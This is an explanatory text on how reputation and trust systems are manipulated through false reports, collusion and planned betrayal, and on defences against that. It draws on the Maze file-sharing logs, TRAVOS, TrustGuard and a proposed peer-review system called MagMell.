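An agent can mislead others without inventing any identities. Suppose seller S has done 20 jobs and 16 went well, so the beta estimate of its success rate is 17/22, or 0.77. Each row below starts from that record.

| | What enters the record | S's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated praise | A friend reports 20 successes that never happened | 0.88 |
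| Slander | A rival reports 20 failures that never happened | 0.40 |
| Collusion | S does 20 worthless jobs for a friend, who reports them all as successes | 0.88 |
| Building a record in order to betray | S does 20 small jobs well for strangers, and plans to cheat on a large one | 0.88 |

A single agent can make false reports, whether inflated praise or slander. Here slander changes the score more than inflated praise does, because S's record was already good and invented successes mostly repeat it.

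Collusion is when separate parties coordinate their reports or exchanges to mislead others. Colluders often lie, but in the table the jobs took place and the reports are accurate. These reports mislead because S and its friend did the jobs only to produce a record, which is no evidence of how S treats anyone else. In the last row, even the customers are independent, and the record is misleading only because S is about to change its behaviour.

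In *Collusion in peer-to-peer systems*, Lo Cigno and Ciccarelli (2009) call an agent a "traitor" if it earns a good reputation alone and then stops cooperating. A "mole" also begins honestly but later joins a colluding group. A search for suspicious groups may find a mole but not a traitor, because a traitor has no accomplices.

A system can rule out slander by accepting only positive reports. However, honest agents then can't report agents that falsely promote themselves, as Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru point out in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*.

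### When betrayal pays

Suppose honest exchange earns an agent 1 per round, and after each round there is a 0.95 chance of another. Its expected earnings from future rounds are

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19.

If the agent cheats and everyone then refuses to deal with it, it loses this 19. Betrayal therefore pays if it brings in over 19 more than the agent would have earned honestly in that round. For earnings of v per round and a chance w of another round, the test is

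extra gain > v × w/(1 − w).

When w is 0.5, an extra gain of just over 1 is enough, but when w is 0.99, the gain must be more than 99. For an agent about to leave, w is 0, so any extra gain is enough.

The agent's past record doesn't appear in the formula. A long record of honest work can even increase the danger, because it attracts larger jobs. Agents can protect themselves by never giving a partner a job where the partner could gain more by cheating than it expects to earn from later trade.

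The test assumes that partners react to cheating at once. If a score takes L rounds to reflect cheating, the agent can cheat in all L rounds and lose only the trade after them. With v = 1, the extra gain per round needed to make cheating worthwhile falls to w^L/(1 − w^L).

| Rounds of cheating before anyone reacts | Extra gain per round that makes betrayal pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
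| 14 | 0.95 |

An agent that can serve many customers at once doesn't have to wait that long. If it cheats 20 of them in one round for an extra 1 each, it has already gained more than 19.

Scores that count all deals equally can remove the penalty for cheating. Suppose customers accept any seller with an estimate of at least 0.9. A seller completes 18 deals worth 1 each, which brings its estimate to 0.95, and then cheats on a deal worth 100. Its estimate falls only to 19/21, or 0.905, so customers keep buying from it. After 19 more honest deals, its estimate is back at 0.95 and it can cheat again.

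If each deal counted in proportion to its value, the record would contain 18 units of success and 100 of failure. The estimate would drop to 0.16, and the seller would need 890 more honest deals worth 1 to get back to 0.9.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that agents can exploit four published trust models indefinitely by alternating between cooperation and cheating. They also proved that no single fixed cycle can exploit a fifth model, AER, forever.

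### Smart cheaters in a simulated market

Designers often test trust models against agents that cheat at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), Kerr and Cohen tested five models against agents that planned their cheating.

The simulated market had 100 buyers, 750 sellers and 1,000 products, and ran for 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated half the time at random, and a third followed a cheating strategy. All sellers charged the same price for a given product. An honest sale earned the seller 25% of the price, while a seller who cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price. The extra gain from cheating was therefore three times the honest profit. By the temptation test, with w at 0.95, that makes cheating more profitable than honesty if a seller can cheat for six rounds before anyone reacts. In the simulation, buyers needed 14 days to discover that a seller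 had cheated them.

The five models work as follows:

- **Tran and Cohen:** buyers learn only from their own purchases.
- **Beta reputation system:** buyers add up everyone's reports.
- **TRAVOS:** Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, have buyers use their own experience if they have enough, and otherwise weight other agents' reports by those agents' past accuracy.
- **Yu and Singh:** buyers use their own experience if they have enough, and otherwise ask their neighbours, who can refer them to others.
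- **Basic Trunits:** sellers must put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale, and lose them if they cheat.

The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of each run.

| | Cheats at random | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens new accounts | Several strategies at once |
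|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 6,765% |
| Beta reputation system | 63% | 126% | 59% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 578% |

Random cheating was less profitable than honesty under four of the five models. But cheating only on large sales was more profitable under four of the five, and sellers could do it without new accounts or false reports. Basic Trunits resisted it because a large sale required a large stake. The strategies in the last two columns used new or additional accounts.

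Of the four models based on reports or experience, TRAVOS did best against sellers that cheated at random but worst against sellers that cheated on large sales. Kerr and Cohen suggest that a TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller stops using other buyers' reports, and so misses their warnings when the seller starts to cheat.

The trust models had an advantage because buyers always reported honestly, reports reached everyone, and the researchers didn't tune the cheating strategies. But cheats made up two thirds of the sellers and stayed in the market, while honest sellers sometimes left and newcomers without a record took their place. The exact percentages depend on this market, but the results are good evidence that a model can stop sellers that cheat at random and still reward those that plan their cheating.

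### Collusion in the Maze network

Researchers at Peking University ran Maze, a file-sharing network whose central server logged every transfer. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, examined a month of these logs from early 2005, which covered more than 161,000 users and 32 million transfers.

Users with more points got faster downloads. An upload earned 1.5 points per megabyte. A download used 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 MB of a file, and the rate fell in steps to 0.1 for anything above 800 MB. Users had voted for this imbalance to encourage uploading, but it also let two of them create points by trading with each other. If each sent the other a 3,000 MB film, each would earn 4,500 points and lose 690, for a gain of 3,810.

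Lian and colleagues built four detectors.

| What the detector looks for | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same content sent repeatedly to the same user | 148 links that carried over ten times as much data as they would have without repeats | Changing one bit of a file hides the repetition |
| Two users who mostly serve each other | 73 of the 28,000 pairs that had uploaded to each other | Misses every other pattern |
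| Many receiving accounts on few machines | Some uploaders whose receivers averaged up to seven accounts per machine | Finds only Sybil accounts |
| Most of a user's uploads going to one machine | Seven users who had uploaded over 50 GB and sent more than 60% of it to one machine | Hard to know where to set the thresholds |

Some cases look blatant. One user uploaded the same 3 GB disc image 29 times. In another case, a user whom the researchers call Fred sent 24 GB to a user they call Gary, but only 1.7 GB to everyone else. Gary sent Fred 23 GB and everyone else 5 GB. Colluding groups rarely had more than two members.

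The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether two users who exchanged a lot of data were colluding or were just friends with similar tastes. The repetition detector flagged Ted, the month's heaviest uploader, who had sent 3.8 terabytes. Ted's repeated files went to users scattered across the network, so the researchers concluded that Ted was probably honest. Because they had no confirmed cases of collusion, they couldn't calculate how often the detectors were wrong. The suspected colluders were a very small share of users, but the detectors could find only people who made little effort to hide.

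#### How EigenTrust ranked the suspects

The researchers also ran EigenTrust on the logs, with ten well-known users as the pre-trusted peers. They set each user's opinion of another in proportion to how much the first had downloaded from the second. Among users who had uploaded similar amounts, one group scored about a thousand times lower than the rest. Some suspected colluders were in that group, but many were not.

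Wayne, an apparently honest user, was in the low group. Wayne had served 722 users on 614 machines, mostly at the same university. People there exchanged 15 terabytes among themselves and downloaded 5.6 from outside, but uploaded only 0.17 to the rest of the network. Little trust therefore flowed into the university from outside, which lowered Wayne's score.

Larry, a suspected colluder, had sent 29 of 29.7 GB to colluding partners. But Ted, a pre-trusted user, had downloaded 734 KB from Larry, and that transfer moved Larry up from 1,905th place to 334th. Ted had probably just wanted a file, so the download was weak evidence that Larry was trustworthy.

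This test used only the volume of downloads, while Kamvar and colleagues' original EigenTrust also subtracts unsatisfactory ones. Subtracting them wouldn't have helped Wayne, whose problem was a lack of customers outside the university.

The share of uploads going to a single machine distinguished the cases better. It was high for all 14 suspected colluders in the comparison and low for Wayne and one other user, both of whom served mainly their own area. However, this measure had helped identify some of the 14, so the comparison isn't an independent test.

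### Weighting witnesses by their accuracy

TRAVOS deals with false reports by checking whether a witness's earlier reports came true. Suppose a witness reports 17 successes and 1 failure for a seller, which gives an estimate of 0.9. The agent looks back at earlier occasions when this witness gave an estimate between 0.8 and 1 and the agent then dealt with the seller in question. It uses the outcomes to calculate ρ, the probability that the success rate after such reports really is between 0.8 and 1. It then moves the new report towards 0.5, the estimate for a stranger:

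adjusted estimate = 0.5 + ρ × (reported estimate − 0.5).

The agent also increases the report's uncertainty, so that it counts as fewer observations. The formulas of Teacy and colleagues give these results:

| What happened after the witness's similar reports | ρ | The new report counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No experience yet | 0.2 | 0.8 successes and 0.3 failures |
| 10 successes out of 10 | 0.91 | 12.2 successes and 1.0 failures |
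| 2 successes out of 10 | almost 0 | almost nothing |

A liar can't get around this by exaggerating. If a new witness claimed 1,000 successes and no failures, the report would count as only 1.1 successes and 0.4 failures.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 101 sellers and 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses reversed their estimates, so 0.9 became 0.1. They compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that discards reports far from the majority view. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's errors shrank as the agent gained experience with each witness, while the other method didn't improve. When all of them lied, both methods did worse than ignoring the reports and giving every seller 0.5, though TRAVOS made smaller errors than the other method.

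TRAVOS assumes that behaviour doesn't change over time. But a witness could report accurately for months and then lie about one seller for a large payment, so the temptation test applies to witnesses as well as sellers.

The method can also discount honest witnesses. If a seller treats its regular customers well and newcomers badly, the regulars' good reports won't match a newcomer's experience. The newcomer is right to give those reports little weight when predicting its own treatment, but a low weight isn't evidence that the regulars lied. Discarding reports that differ from the majority is worse for honest minorities. If a seller serves 18 customers well and cheats two, the two accurate complaints may be discarded as outliers.

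### Asking for proof that a deal took place

TrustGuard, which Qi, Shen and colleagues describe in *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, accepts feedback only with secure proof of a transaction. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the proof is an identifier that the other party has digitally signed. Under this rule, a rival that has never bought from S can't slander it, and a friend can't praise S for jobs that never happened.

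Requiring proof of an exchange doesn't stop colluders that carry out real exchanges. Fred and Gary, for example, could have proved every transfer. The rule therefore works only if staging an exchange takes more effort than the resulting praise is worth. In Maze, the colluders' machines were usually close together on the network, so they could move a lot of data with little effort.

Requiring proof can also keep victims from filing complaints. If a seller could take the payment and then refuse to sign, the buyer would have no proof to attach. TrustGuard avoids this by making the two sides exchange proofs in a single step that completes for both or for neither.

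### Giving large deals more weight

PeerTrust, another model that Qi and colleagues describe, gives critical transactions more weight than minor ones. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, propose a formula in which a deal of value x has the weight

1/(1 + exp(−λx)).

A seller's reputation rises or falls by this weight times its current level. In the paper's example, a seller is honest in five deals worth 700 each and then cheats on one worth 2,000. The seller loses more reputation than if all deals counted equally, but the formula corrects only a small part of the problem. With λ at 0.001, the value in the paper's tables, the large deal has only 1.3 times the weight of a small one. The weight is always between 0.5 and 1, so even an honest deal worth almost nothing raises a seller's reputation by half. If we ignore the discount for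 repeated deals with the same buyer, cheating on the large deal removes 88% of the seller's reputation, and six tiny honest deals are enough to restore it.

Weighting in direct proportion to value avoids this, but it assumes that the system can verify the value. Two colluders could report a high value for a worthless job, or pass the same money back and forth. Proportional weights also heavily penalize honest sellers that take on a large job and fail by accident. In the earlier example, the estimate would fall from 0.95 to 0.16 whether the seller had stolen the 100 or just made a mistake.

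TrustGuard makes reputations slow to build and quick to lose, which leaves a traitor less time to profit. Hoffman and colleagues point out that reacting strongly to bad reports also makes slander more effective. If the system reacts weakly, slander does less harm, but a real cheat can continue for longer.

### Finding closed groups

A group whose members praise only one another is suspicious, but such groups are hard to find. The simplest kind is a clique, in which every member praises every other. Finding a clique of a given size is an NP-complete problem, so no known method can solve all large cases quickly. Practical detectors therefore use shortcuts that can miss some groups.

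Colluders can also work together without forming a clique. Hoffman and colleagues describe teams that take turns cheating. While one team cheats, the other behaves honestly, builds up its own reputation and supports the cheats' reputations for as long as it can. Then they swap roles. Two members may never deal with each other directly, and may help each other only by giving bad ratings to agents that complained about a third member.

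Honest agents also form tight groups. For example, students at one university share files over a fast local network, and BitTorrent's fast peers upload mainly to one another. Gaur and colleagues give less weight to repeated deals between the same two agents. This limits mutual praise, but it also reduces the credit for a long, genuine working relationship.

How a group treats outsiders is better evidence of collusion than how often its members trade with each other. An agent can give one member a small job and judge the result for itself. This test would expose a group that does no real work, but not one that does small jobs well in order to cheat on a large one.

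### Combining defences in scientific publishing

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, November 2026) proposes MagMell, a system that combines several of these defences. Researchers would publish freely and assess one another's papers afterwards. MagMell exists only as a specification, which Prost tested on synthetic data.

MagMell's design borrows from treatments that combine several drugs so that a virus resistant to one is still vulnerable to another. It would use signals chosen so that trying to raise one tends to lower another.

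| Manipulation | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| A ring of authors who cite one another | Number of citations | Share of citations from outside the group |
| Automated reviewing | Number of reviews | Plausibility, given how fast people can read |
| Agreeing with the expected majority | Apparent accuracy of reviews | Information the reviews add |
| Building a reputation and then exploiting it | Short-term score | Support from independent sources over time |

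An author's score is the lowest of the signals instead of their average. Suppose an author has 0.6 on each of three signals, and a citation ring raises two of them to 0.9 but lowers the third to 0.3. The average rises to 0.7, but the author's score falls to 0.3.

Most of the signals only screen for abnormal behaviour, so an author in the normal range gains nothing by scoring better on them. A typical screen flags roughly the lowest 2% of accounts. A collusion ring that made up 10% of a field would mostly go undetected, because its members would be too common to look abnormal. Prost therefore adds a fixed limit that flags anyone who returns more than half of the recognition they receive.

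The next table shows how an author's rank changed, in percentage points, when a ring added 100 citations.

| | Lowest signal | Average of signals | Recognition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researcher | −58 | −15 | +26 |
| Newcomer with one strong paper | −62 | −12 | +38 |
| Researcher in a narrow field | −41 | −3 | +41 |

Most of the protection against the ring came from using several measures, since even averaging them kept the ring from benefiting. Taking the minimum instead mattered more against fake identities, which raised ranks when the measures were averaged. Small manipulations could still succeed. For example, adding five machine-generated papers raised an author's rank by 1 to 3 points.

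#### What honest researchers lose

Honest researchers' ranks correlated less closely with their true quality under the minimum (0.51) than under the average (0.62). About 5% of honest accounts lost at least ten rank points to a screen, a loss that would send them to a human examiner. When the simulation included honest researchers with unusual habits, such as fast reading, frequent mutual citation or an audience mostly in their own field, 9.5% of them went to an examiner, compared with 3.5% of the other honest researchers.

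Discounting citations from within a field is a particular problem for small fields, whose members have few outsiders to cite them. With the full discount, a typical researcher in a small field ranked at the 41st percentile. A smaller discount for small fields raised this to the 54th, but would also give a small citation ring more credit.

#### Staking reputation on a review

MagMell would discourage slander and empty praise by making reviewers stake some of their own reputation on each assessment. The system would later compare the paper's success among independent readers with a forecast made at the time of the review. For example, a reviewer might stake 10 points on a criticism. Under Prost's suggested settings, and leaving out a separate bonus for informative reviews, the reviewer gets back 11.2 points if the paper does 0.4 worse than forecast on a scale from −1 to 1, and 8.2 if it does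 0.4 better. A reviewer who staked 10 points on praise would get back 8.8 if the paper did 0.4 worse than forecast, because Prost penalizes unfounded criticism more heavily than unfounded praise.

The heavier penalty also deters some honest critics. In a simulation, reviewers who were indifferent to risk criticized 39% of clearly overrated papers under the heavier penalty, down from 42%, and the most cautious reviewers criticized 15%, down from 19%. The penalty could also leave criticism mainly to established researchers, who are harmed less by losing reputation.

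The system would never judge most criticism, because few people read a paper once it has been criticized, and so there is seldom enough evidence to tell whether the critic was right. In that case the system returns the stake without a gain or a loss, which protects honest critics whose view nobody has tested but also spares slanderers. The stake can stay locked for one to two years, so even a critic who was right may wait that long and earn nothing.
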